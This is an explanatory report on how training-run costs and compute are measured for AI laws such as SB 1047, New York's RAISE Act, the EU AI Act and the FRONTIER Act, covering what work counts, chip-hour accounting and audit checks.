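# How to measure what a training run costs for regulatory purposes

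## Laws that depend on what training costs

A training run is the computing job, or series of jobs, that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. For the largest models, a run uses thousands of specialized chips, called accelerators, for weeks or months. Few companies can pay for that, and since 2024 lawmakers in California, New York and Washington have used the cost of training to define which developers should publish safety plans, hire auditors or report accidents. Such a rule contains a cost threshold, a dollar figure above which a legal duty applies. It usually also contains a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, most often 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

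The sum behind a cost threshold is short:

cost of the run = (chip-hours counted × price per chip-hour) + other costs counted

A chip-hour is one accelerator reserved or used for one hour, so ten chips running for a day make 240 chip-hours. People can dispute which chip-hours are "counted" and what price to apply to them. The count could include or exclude any hours the developer spent on failed attempts before the run that worked, or on adjusting the model in the months afterwards. The "other costs" could include salaries and data, or nothing at all.

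The price of computing is harder to determine. A developer that rents its chips has an invoice, though it may include a large discount. A developer that owns its chips paid for them up front, possibly years earlier, so an accountant has to work out an hourly price using depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years the chips are used. Other developers buy computing from a related party, meaning a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Related companies can charge each other almost any price. Tax authorities have handled this problem for decades by estimating the arm's-length price, which is what unrelated companies would have agreed to for the same thing.

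### California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature included a threshold for training cost in dollars in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. New York's legislature used the same approach in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which it passed on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. According to *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, New York's lawmakers modeled the act on the California bill but narrowed it to avoid the same opposition.

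The California and New York definitions are similar but differ in small words. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial archive copy, contains the California wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the New York wording as passed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing counted | the computing power that trained the model | "compute used in the final training run" |
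| Price | "average market prices of cloud compute" | "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" |
| Date of the price | start of training | start of training |
| Who works it out | "reasonably assessed by the developer" | "reasonably assessed by the person doing the training" |
| Main test | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
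| Lower test | over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations, for fine-tuning a covered model | over $5 million, for distilling a frontier model |
| First duties begin | before training | before deployment |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data. Distillation means using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

In the main test that both legislatures chose, a model had to exceed both an operations figure and a dollar figure, so the dollar figure could only exclude models from the law. Both also used the market-price method, which values a run at what its chip-hours would have cost to rent, whatever the developer actually paid. This avoids many complications, because an owner, a renter with a discount and a company with a generous investor all get the same figure for the same chip-hours, but it requires finding the average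 rental price.

New York's extra words narrow the task a little. "Published" seems to exclude the private contract prices that large customers negotiate, and "in the United States" settles which market to look at. "Final training run" reduces the number of hours counted. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill counted compute used "in training a model", and legislators added the narrower phrase before passage but did not define it. The definition's opening words, "the cost incurred to pay for compute", do not fit a company that owns its chips and pays nobody for the hours. The sensible reading is that the market-price clause governs, because otherwise it would have no effect for such a company, but a lawyer whose client is just over the threshold could argue that the opening words govern instead.

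The two texts also differ in when a developer's duties begin. SB 1047 would have required a developer to have cybersecurity protections, a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol in place before it began training a covered model. The developer would therefore have had to forecast its chip-hours, and a run that went on longer than planned could have crossed $100 million partway through. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the duties began before deployment, when the developer would already have a record of its chip-hours and would need only the price from an earlier date.

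California's drafters allowed the thresholds to change over time. From 2027, a state agency would have set the number of operations by regulation, while the dollar figures would have stayed in the statute and risen each year with the state's consumer price index. That index tracks prices such as rent and groceries. Computing can get cheaper while those prices rise, in which case the inflation adjustment widens the exemption instead of holding it steady.

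New York also used its "compute cost" to decide who was a "large developer" and therefore had duties under the law. The term covered anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total compute costs on frontier models. The spending total made no difference to a company with one $100 million model, but it meant that a company that only distilled could train several $6 million models and stay outside the law until their combined cost passed $100 million. In both states the developer made the assessment itself. Under the New York text, a developer that reasonably concluded it was below the threshold owed the state nothing, not even notice of how it had reached that conclusion.

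In 2026 the New York legislature repealed the whole article containing the cost test and replaced it with the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, bill S8828. The new article keeps the 10^26 figure and specifies that the count includes the original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications. Its dollar threshold applies to revenue instead of training cost. A "large frontier developer" is now one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, another law-firm account, notes that the revenue threshold matches SB 53, the law California enacted after the veto, and that New York's enforcement will start in January 2027. A revenue test is attractive largely because companies already report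 their revenue.

### Training cost as a clue in the EU AI Act

Cost has a smaller role in the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which identifies general-purpose models "with systemic risk", presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model by decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These criteria include the amount of computation used for training, according to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Officials may measure that computation in operations or infer it from "a combination of other variables such as estimated cost of training", along with estimated time and energy use.

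Annex XIII sets no euro threshold and uses training cost only as evidence of how much computation a developer used. If a developer spent $60 million renting chips, an official who divides that by a list price of $3.00 an hour will estimate 20 million chip-hours. But if the developer negotiated a price of $1.50, it used 40 million, and the official has missed half the computation. For this purpose, the official needs the price the developer actually paid, whereas the drafters of SB 1047 had good reasons to ignore it.

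### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would bring spending back into the test. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. In the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", whatever it spent. Money decides how much more it owes:

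| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI-related development expenditures over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | publish a risk framework, have an annual independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | retain a licensed independent verification organization |

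A developer is in a tier only if it meets both figures in that tier's row, so a start-up that had spent $3 billion on research and sold almost nothing would be in neither. Developers must check again on the first day of every month, looking back over the preceding 36 months.

"AI-related development expenditures" are "amounts paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce" that are "attributable to" AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". This covers far more than a training run, including failed experiments and, on any ordinary reading, researchers' salaries. The definition applies "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so it doesn't matter whether the company charges them against profit at once or spreads them over several years. A company that buys chips to develop models would therefore seem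 to count the full purchase price when it pays, rather than part of it each year. If the same chips also serve customers, some share of the price is presumably not "attributable" to development, but the definition contains no formula for the split.

It also counts what the company paid or became liable to pay, rather than a market price. A discount therefore lowers the total, which it could not do under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act.

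Affiliates' revenues and spending count together with the developer's own. The House text defines an affiliate as an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled through one, or shares a controller with another entity through one. Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The amended New York law covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The House drafters probably meant the same, but their text needs to be corrected. Neither definition sets a percentage of ownership that amounts to control, which leaves open how to treat a cloud company that holds a large minority stake in a developer.

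The US House of Representatives bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise but not lower them to reflect inflation, more efficient hardware and algorithms, and changes in the cost of training. The bill's rulemaking section also lists the other regulations this official would write, on frameworks, auditors, model modifications and reporting procedures, but it does not include a rule on how to measure expenditures.

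Companies would have reason to care about the result of the measurement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency or verification rules. It also describes a clause that would stop states from imposing new obligations of the same kind on developers, and names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as its targets. If Congress passed the bill as written, a spending test would replace the revenue tests that the two states use.

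Congress is not close to doing so. By early September, the bill had been referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was then pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, concluded that efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled.

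By December, the main obstacle was time. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) treats a federal standard as a possible result of that change. The spending test might also return as part of a larger bill. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone piece of the broader Great American AI Act.

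### An example run

One training run, with invented prices, is enough to show how far the method of costing can move the answer.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days, day and night |
| Chip-hours | 20,000 × 90 × 24 = 43.2 million |
| Operations | about 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Purchase price, installed | $50,000 per chip |
| Power and upkeep | $0.20 per chip-hour |
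| Market rent | $3.00 per chip-hour |
| Cost threshold | $100 million |

The operations figure assumes that each chip completes about 900 trillion useful operations a second, averaged over the whole run.

By the market-price method, the run costs 43.2 million × $3.00, or $129.6 million. That is almost $30 million over the threshold, and the run also exceeds 10^26 operations, so SB 1047 would have covered it. The margin depends heavily on the chip. At this speed and rent, a run reaches $100 million at roughly 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so it meets both parts of the California test at nearly the same size. With a chip that did twice the work for the same rent, a developer could use about 2.2 × 10^26 operations before the cost reached $100 million.

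The run costs less than $100 million at any price below about $2.31 per chip-hour, and a developer that owns its chips can calculate a price that low without hiding anything. Suppose it spreads the $50,000 per chip evenly over five years of continuous use, which comes to about $1.14 an hour. If it then adds $0.20 an hour for power and upkeep, and nothing for the money tied up in the hardware, it can put the cost of the run at about $58 million.

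## Which work counts as part of a training run

The two results for the example run, $129.6 million and about $58 million, are based on the same 43.2 million chip-hours. Those hours cover a single job that ran for 90 days without a fault. Developers do much other computing before and after such a job, and counting it or leaving it out can change the total more than the choice of price does.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

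The best-known figure for a training cost comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, multiplied the Nvidia H800 chip-hours it had used to train its V3 language model by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from a very large body of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
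| Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total covers only the "official training" and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The reported hours look sound, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to predict about 2.5 million hours. The total is close to what the original RAISE Act required.

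Many people took the $5.6 million figure for V3 as the price of building the model from nothing. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) objected in *DeepSeek Debates* that it covers a narrow part of the cost. They estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history, and put its total server investment at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate the machines. Those totals don't measure the cost of V3 either, because DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies also use them for trading and for serving customers. For just under two months, training V3 used 2,048 of the roughly 50,000 chips that Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek could use. The cost of developing V3 lies somewhere between $5.6 million and $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek has not published the research hours that would narrow the range.

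In September 2025 DeepSeek gave an even lower figure, $294,000, for R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. According to a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train a forerunner and for 80 hours to train R1 itself, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to make training data. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, the one pre-training produces, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 was trained from V3's base (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*), so leaving the base out cuts R1's cost by 95%. The $294,000 also appears to omit preparatory trials with a smaller model on older A100 chips, which DeepSeek acknowledged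 for the first time in the same disclosure, according to CTV News.

### Seven principles and the industry's alternative

In 2025 the researchers Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier proposed seven principles for deciding what to count:

1. Count the cost and computing of all development work unless an exemption applies.
2. Exempt what went into open resources that already existed.
3. Exempt work done to reduce risks.
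4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemized reports.
6. Keep the cost and compute thresholds independent of each other.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

Principle 6 departs from the main tests in California and New York, which a model met only if it exceeded both figures.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier argued against the *Issue Brief* of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The *Issue Brief* recommended excluding more work from the count, and the three researchers objected that this would let developers do substantial parts of their work without regulators seeing it. The Forum was writing about counting operations, but a developer could ask for the same exclusions under a cost threshold.

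The Forum would exclude "recomputations", by which it means gradient checkpointing, a technique that saves memory by calculating some intermediate values twice. It reasons that the repeated operations do nothing for the model's abilities. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a count of operations, but not out of a cost in dollars, because the developer still uses the chips for those hours.

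The Forum offers no rule for counting restarts after a failure. Failures are routine on large clusters. When the open research model BLOOM was being trained on 384 chips, one or two failed each week, according to *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). Developers save copies of the model during training and return to an earlier copy after a bad failure. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this with V3. If the developer in the example had repeated ten days of work, the extra 4.8 million chip-hours would have cost $14.4 million at market rent, and leaving them out would lower the total by 10%.

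A phrase like "final training run" allows a much larger omission. Suppose the run goes wrong on day 60, and the developer starts a new job from the copy it saved on day 50. The new job needs only 40 more days, or $57.6 million, and the developer could call that the final run. But the first 50 days produced the parameters the new job started from, so on any sensible reading they should count. Only the ten lost days are open to argument. A drafter could settle the point by counting every job that contributed parameters to the finished model, back to the one that started from random numbers.

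The Forum would also exclude discarded branches, which are versions that a developer trains for a while and then drops, because information from them is not "explicitly included in the final model". If the developer in the example trains one model on 20,000 chips for 60 days, then continues it in four different ways for 30 days each, with 20,000 chips per version, and keeps one, the total is $259.2 million. Excluding the three discarded versions halves it.

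Whether that is right depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to predict what a finished model can do, the Forum has a reasonable case, although the developer did use the discarded branches to learn which one to keep. But a dollar threshold presumably also exists to spare companies that could not afford the legal duties, and a company that can pay for four branches can afford them. For a cost rule, Casper, Bailey and Schreier seem to have the better argument.

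They also disagree with the Forum about products that contain several models. Under the Forum's rule, models trained separately count as separate unless the developer also trained them at least partly together. This works well for a chat model with a small safety filter. But a developer could train four specialist models at $90 million each and add a program that passes each question to the right one. No model would reach $100 million, even though the product would have cost $360 million.

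### Experiments and unreleased models

Developers test ideas on smaller models before a large run, and this work is probably the largest of the disputed items. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the computing behind a model, including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, comes to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, with a median of 2.2. A count limited to the final run could therefore miss between 17% and 75% of the computing. For the example run, these multiples give a total cost of between $156 million and $518 million.

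They applied the range to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, based on thin evidence. Smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the main run, and OPT-175B's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. BLOOM's smaller versions took about 63% of that project's computing. Researchers had also found about half as much experimentation as training across Meta's AI infrastructure. None of this evidence came from GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so the range is an extrapolation for those two models.

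More recent figures are higher. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share in final runs | R&D computing ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
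| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

All three ratios are above the top of the 2024 range, but they cover a wider set of costs. A company's research spending includes models it never released and ideas for models it has not yet built, so an accountant can't estimate one model's full cost by multiplying the cost of its final run by ten. The final-run costs are also estimates. Denain and Wu assumed rents of mostly $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. One MiniMax video model could have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and without that model family MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%.

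How much OpenAI spent on training in 2024 depends on what counts as training. Press reports put the company's spending that year at $3 billion for training computing and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI, the research group that made the original estimate, took the second figure to mean $2 billion of research computing in 2024 itself. It does not know how OpenAI separated the two categories. The final training runs cost about $480 million, so most of what OpenAI reportedly labeled as training spending went to other work. A law that counted all training spending, rather than only the cost of final runs, could cover about six times as much.

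### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models

Reinforcement learning used to take so little compute that including it barely changed the total for a training run. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took less than 0.2% of its chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax later spent three weeks on the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, which used about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $0.53 million. That is about fifty times as many chip-hours as V3's post-training used.

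Epoch AI has warned that if this work keeps yielding large gains for little computing, a developer could stay well under an operations threshold and build a model far more capable than those the threshold was meant to catch. Leaving reinforcement learning out of the count would make the problem worse. It would also distort a cost total more than an operations total, because each operation costs more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. The model spends much of its time generating answers for scoring, which chips do less efficiently. A developer might describe the hours spent generating answers as running the model instead of training it. A cost rule could count reinforcement learning and include those hours. New York's amended law counts reinforcement learning toward its operations total.

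Synthetic data, training material that a model writes, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Patel and colleagues suspected in January 2025 that DeepSeek had needed significant computing to generate R1's data. DeepSeek later reported using 5,000 chip-hours for it, about 3% of R1's total. The share would be far larger for a developer that generated most of its pre-training text with a model.

A teacher model can cost more than all the other work that goes into a distilled model. If a developer spends $6 million distilling the example run's model into a smaller one, the smaller model cost either $6 million or $135.6 million, depending on whether the teacher counts. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem neatly by setting a separate threshold for distilled models, so nobody had to calculate the teacher's cost.

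Adding the full cost of every teacher model can also count the same work twice. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series as a teacher in V3's post-training, and R1 started from V3's base, so a rule should count each stage only once for any model. A developer also may not know what a teacher cost if another company owns it. Denain and Wu noted Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. In such a case, the student's developer could at most report what it paid for the outputs, or what they would have cost at list price.

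### Earlier base models and open resources

A developer that starts from its own earlier model has a similar choice about what to include. Tax courts have dealt with a version of this choice because related companies often develop technology under a cost-sharing arrangement, in which each pays part of the development costs and receives part of the rights. If one company contributes existing technology, the others have to pay for it.

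In *Facebook v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court had to value such a contribution. Facebook's American parent and its Irish subsidiary had begun sharing costs in 2010, when the company already had a working platform and hundreds of millions of users. Facebook valued the parent's contribution at about $6.3 billion, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) argued for about $19.9 billion. The court upheld the regulation and the agency's choice of method, which compares what the subsidiary could expect to earn under the arrangement with what it could expect to earn by licensing the technology instead. But the court rejected some of the agency's inputs and arrived at about $7.8 billion.

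The case suggests that a new project should be charged for what existed before it began. It also suggests that the charge should not be based on expected income, since the highest of the three valuations was more than three times the lowest. The original cost of a base model is easier to establish. It makes sense to count all of that cost toward a threshold for a single model, because the new model starts from all of the old parameters. A threshold for a developer's total spending should count it only once. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month window would exclude a base model entirely once the spending on it was more than three years old.

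Without Casper, Bailey and Schreier's exemption for open resources, a graduate student who fine-tuned a free model over a weekend would have to count the whole cost of the original. But the exemption creates a problem when the developer itself made the free model. Suppose a company spends $95 million on a base model, publishes it, and then spends $30 million on reinforcement learning. If the published base is exempt, the company counts $95 million for the first model and only $30 million for the second. Both fall below a $100 million threshold, although the finished product cost $125 million.

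Publishing first would not help a company whose base cost $120 million, because the base alone would exceed the threshold. Publishing would also give competitors the base for free, so few companies would do it only to avoid a safety law. Still, the gap is easy to close by limiting the exemption to resources that an unrelated party made and published before the project began.

### Safety work

The exemption for risk reduction has a good purpose, which is to keep developers close to a threshold from saving money by canceling safety tests. But much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. DeepSeek described V3's post-training as a way to "align it with human preferences and further unlock its potential". That stage took only 5,000 chip-hours, so whether it counted as safety work made almost no difference to the total. But if a reinforcement learning stage cost $40 million,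 a developer could call all of it safety work and reduce a $129.6 million total to $89.6 million.

A narrower exemption would cover only work that doesn't change the model's parameters, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or building a separate filter. Itemized reports, which are Casper, Bailey and Schreier's fifth principle, would let a regulator see what work the developer had claimed as exempt. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite and counts security and evaluation, so a company that tests more moves closer to the heavier duties.

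### Data, salaries and shares

Little evidence exists on the cost of data. Cottier and colleagues did not count it but acknowledged that it might be significant. A $20 million license for books or news archives would add about 15% to the cost of the example run. If the developer used the same license for three models, the rule would need a way to divide the fee among them. The California bill and the original New York act counted only computing costs, which left out data and salaries.

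Leaving out salaries omits a large part of the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of their four models when equity was included, and 19–33% when it was not. They had to guess how much time each listed contributor spent on a model, and assumed typical pay of about $330,000 a year. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which they considered unusual, partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply. Their estimates also used the cost of owning hardware. Computing costs were about twice as high on average when based on market rents, which would make the staff share smaller.

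Company accounts now offer a rough check. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D computing in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on R&D computing in the first half of the year. Staff made up 25% of the combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The staff figures include share-based pay, but they also include employees who did no research.

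The American chipmaker Xilinx went to court over whether share-based pay counts as a development cost. It shared development costs with its Irish subsidiary but left employees' stock options out of the shared pool, which reduced the subsidiary's payments and therefore Xilinx's taxable income in the United States. The regulation required related companies to share "all" development costs, but in *Xilinx v. Commissioner* (2010) the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sided with the company. Unrelated companies would not have shared the cost of options, and the court held that this arm's-length comparison overrode the regulation's general wording.

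By then the Treasury had rewritten the regulation to name stock-based compensation. Altera, which had a similar arrangement with a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, challenged the new version and won in the Tax Court in 2015. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Altera v. Commissioner* (2019) and upheld the regulation by two votes to one. It relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the ruling is now less secure.

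A law that is meant to count share-based pay should say so explicitly. The FRONTIER Act covers "amounts paid or incurred" and does not mention shares, so a developer could argue that it pays nothing when it grants them. That argument would be weaker than Xilinx's, because the bill contains no arm's-length standard to override its general wording, but enough money could be at stake to make it worth trying.

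A law that explicitly counted employees' stock compensation would also need a date for valuing it. The Treasury's regulation generally measured options when employees exercised them, but let companies with publicly traded stock use the value at the time of the grant. If an AI company's share price rose tenfold between the two dates, the same work would have very different costs depending on which date was used. The grant date suits a threshold better, because with the exercise date, a rise in the share price could push a model over the threshold years after the developer had finished it.

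## Counting chip-hours and dividing a shared cluster's costs

Once a law specifies which work counts, someone has to count the chip-hours it used. The best place to start is the job scheduler, the program that assigns a cluster's chips to waiting jobs. Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, can record who submitted each job, which machines it ran on, when it started and stopped, and whether it finished or failed. These records are enough to calculate each job's chip-hours.

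### Reserved hours and active hours

The example run used exactly 20,000 chips for exactly 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. Suppose instead that the developer reserved 20,500 chips for 95 days, spent the first five days testing the machines and kept 500 chips as spares, and that faults stopped the job for 4% of its 90 days. The chip-hours could then be counted in three ways.

| What the count includes | Chip-hours | Cost at $3.00 |
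|---|---|---|
| Everything reserved (20,500 chips, 95 days) | 46.7 million | $140.2 million |
| Chips held by the job (20,000 chips, 90 days) | 43.2 million | $129.6 million |
| The job's hours without the stoppages | 41.5 million | $124.4 million |

The highest count is the strongest candidate for a cost rule, because a cloud provider would charge for all 46.7 million chip-hours and nobody else could use the chips in the meantime. But that count works badly when a developer reserves a cluster for a year and uses it for many things. A workable rule would count the chip-hours assigned to the job, including stoppages, plus any testing time and spare chips that the developer set aside for that job alone. Under the original RAISE Act, a developer could have argued for the lowest figure.

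Stoppages probably matter less than the 4% suggests. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that chip failures every three hours during the training of Meta's Llama 3 reduced efficiency by only about 1%. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure roughly every 30 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would make a separate log for each chip unmanageable. They suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. Averages are enough to check a total, but they won't reveal a job that someone filed under the wrong name.

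Several runs on one cluster are easy to separate as long as each chip works on one job at a time. If the example run used 20,000 chips for 60 days, then 14,000 for the last 30 days after 6,000 moved to another project, its total would be 28.8 million plus 10.1 million chip-hours. Separating runs is harder when two programs share a chip, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, the standard measurements can't divide a chip's activity between them. This could happen in reinforcement learning if the developer generates answers and updates the model on the same hardware while also serving customers. The simplest rule would count the whole hour toward the run unless the developer can document the other use.

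Developers name their own jobs, so an auditor should account for every hour the cluster had available, not only the hours of jobs labeled as training. A cluster of 25,000 chips offers 54 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the developer assigns 43.2 million to the run, it has to record the other 10.8 million as other jobs, repairs or idle time. If a 2,000-chip job labeled as an experiment began in the same minute that the main run lost 2,000 chips, the auditor could then ask whether that job was part of the run.

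### Checking the hours against the operations

A second check uses the number of arithmetic operations:

operations = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Time is in seconds. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, according to its manufacturer, and utilization is the share of that speed the job actually reached. The example run's chips have a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40% utilization:

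20,000 × 7,776,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.40 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

The European Commission (2025) accepts this method in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models. It also accepts a calculation from the model's design. For many large language models, this is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model trained on. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only the active ones count. A model with 1 trillion active parameters trained on 23.3 trillion tokens would also need about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The two methods draw on different records, so agreement between them is some evidence that the estimate is right.

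Converting operations back into chip-hours is less reliable because it requires knowing the utilization. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. For 1.4 × 10^26 operations on these chips, that means 28.8 million to 86.4 million chip-hours, or $86.4 million to $259.2 million at market rent. An auditor who knew the model's size and its data but not its utilization could not tell whether the run cost more than $100 million. The auditor can usually find out from the training log, which contains the number of tokens processed per second. The example run would have averaged about 3 million tokens a second across the cluster, and an auditor could watch a similar job for an hour to check whether that speed is realistic.

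A chip working at 40% of its peak speed is still occupied for the whole hour, so multiplying the chip-hours by the utilization would wrongly bill the run for only 40% of them. Using the wrong peak speed is another easy mistake. Chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an auditor who assumed 8-bit training for a 16-bit run, at the same utilization, would calculate only half of its chip-hours. The Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer that moves to 8-bit training can do more counted operations for the same money.

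### How much error to allow

The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

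A 30% margin makes sense for a forecast, and the Commission justifies it partly by the need to estimate before training ends. In a cost rule, it would be too loose for a finished run. The example's $129.6 million would become a range of $90.7 million to $168.5 million, which includes the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum uses a tighter figure, but only for approximations such as ignoring minor steps in the calculation, which it would allow if together they change the total by less than 5%. A 5% error in the example run's cost would leave it between $123.1 million and $136.1 million, clearly over the threshold. Scheduler records should make that precision achievable for hours, if not for operations.

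Even the standard formula for counting operations can be off by more than 5%. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% fewer than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Across 23 models with enough published information, estimates based on the model's design and estimates based on its training hardware differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues propose taking the harmonic mean of the two, which leans toward the lower figure.

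The Forum considers both methods valid but finds the design-based one more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based one to regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. The hardware-based method is surely the right choice for a cost threshold, since it starts from chip-hours and the developer pays for those.

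Like the Forum, the Commission leaves out recomputations done to save memory. The two methods will give different results unless the utilization figure leaves them out too. The Commission does count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. A cost rule that copied this approach would require records from the machines that generated the data, which may not be the machines that trained the model.

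### Power records, checkpoints and invoices

Electricity records let an auditor check chip-hours without relying on the developer's own software. Cottier and colleagues estimated energy costs by multiplying chip-hours by each chip's average power draw and by an allowance for cooling and other overheads. An auditor can reverse this calculation to estimate chip-hours from metered electricity. If each chip in the example, with its share of the server, draws 1.4 kilowatts and overheads add 20%, one chip-hour takes 1.68 kilowatt-hours and the whole run takes about 72.6 million. If the auditor wrongly assumed a draw of 1.2 kilowatts, they would calculate 50.4 million chip-hours from the same meter reading instead of 43.2 million, overstating the cost by $21.6 million.

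A power meter can therefore expose a developer that has left out half its hours, but it can't settle a dispute over 10%. It also can't show what the chips were doing, because a cluster draws power when it serves customers too. Finer measurements from inside the chips help with that. In *FLOP around and find out*, an estimator worked out the operations in small training jobs from power draw, memory activity and traffic between chips, with a median error of 10.4%. The paper also tested jobs designed to fool the estimator, as a dishonest operator might. On those, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would put the example run at 0.83 × 10^26 operations, below the compute threshold. The operator also controls the software that reports these measurements, and *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* warns that outsiders currently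 can't tell whether someone has altered or replayed them.

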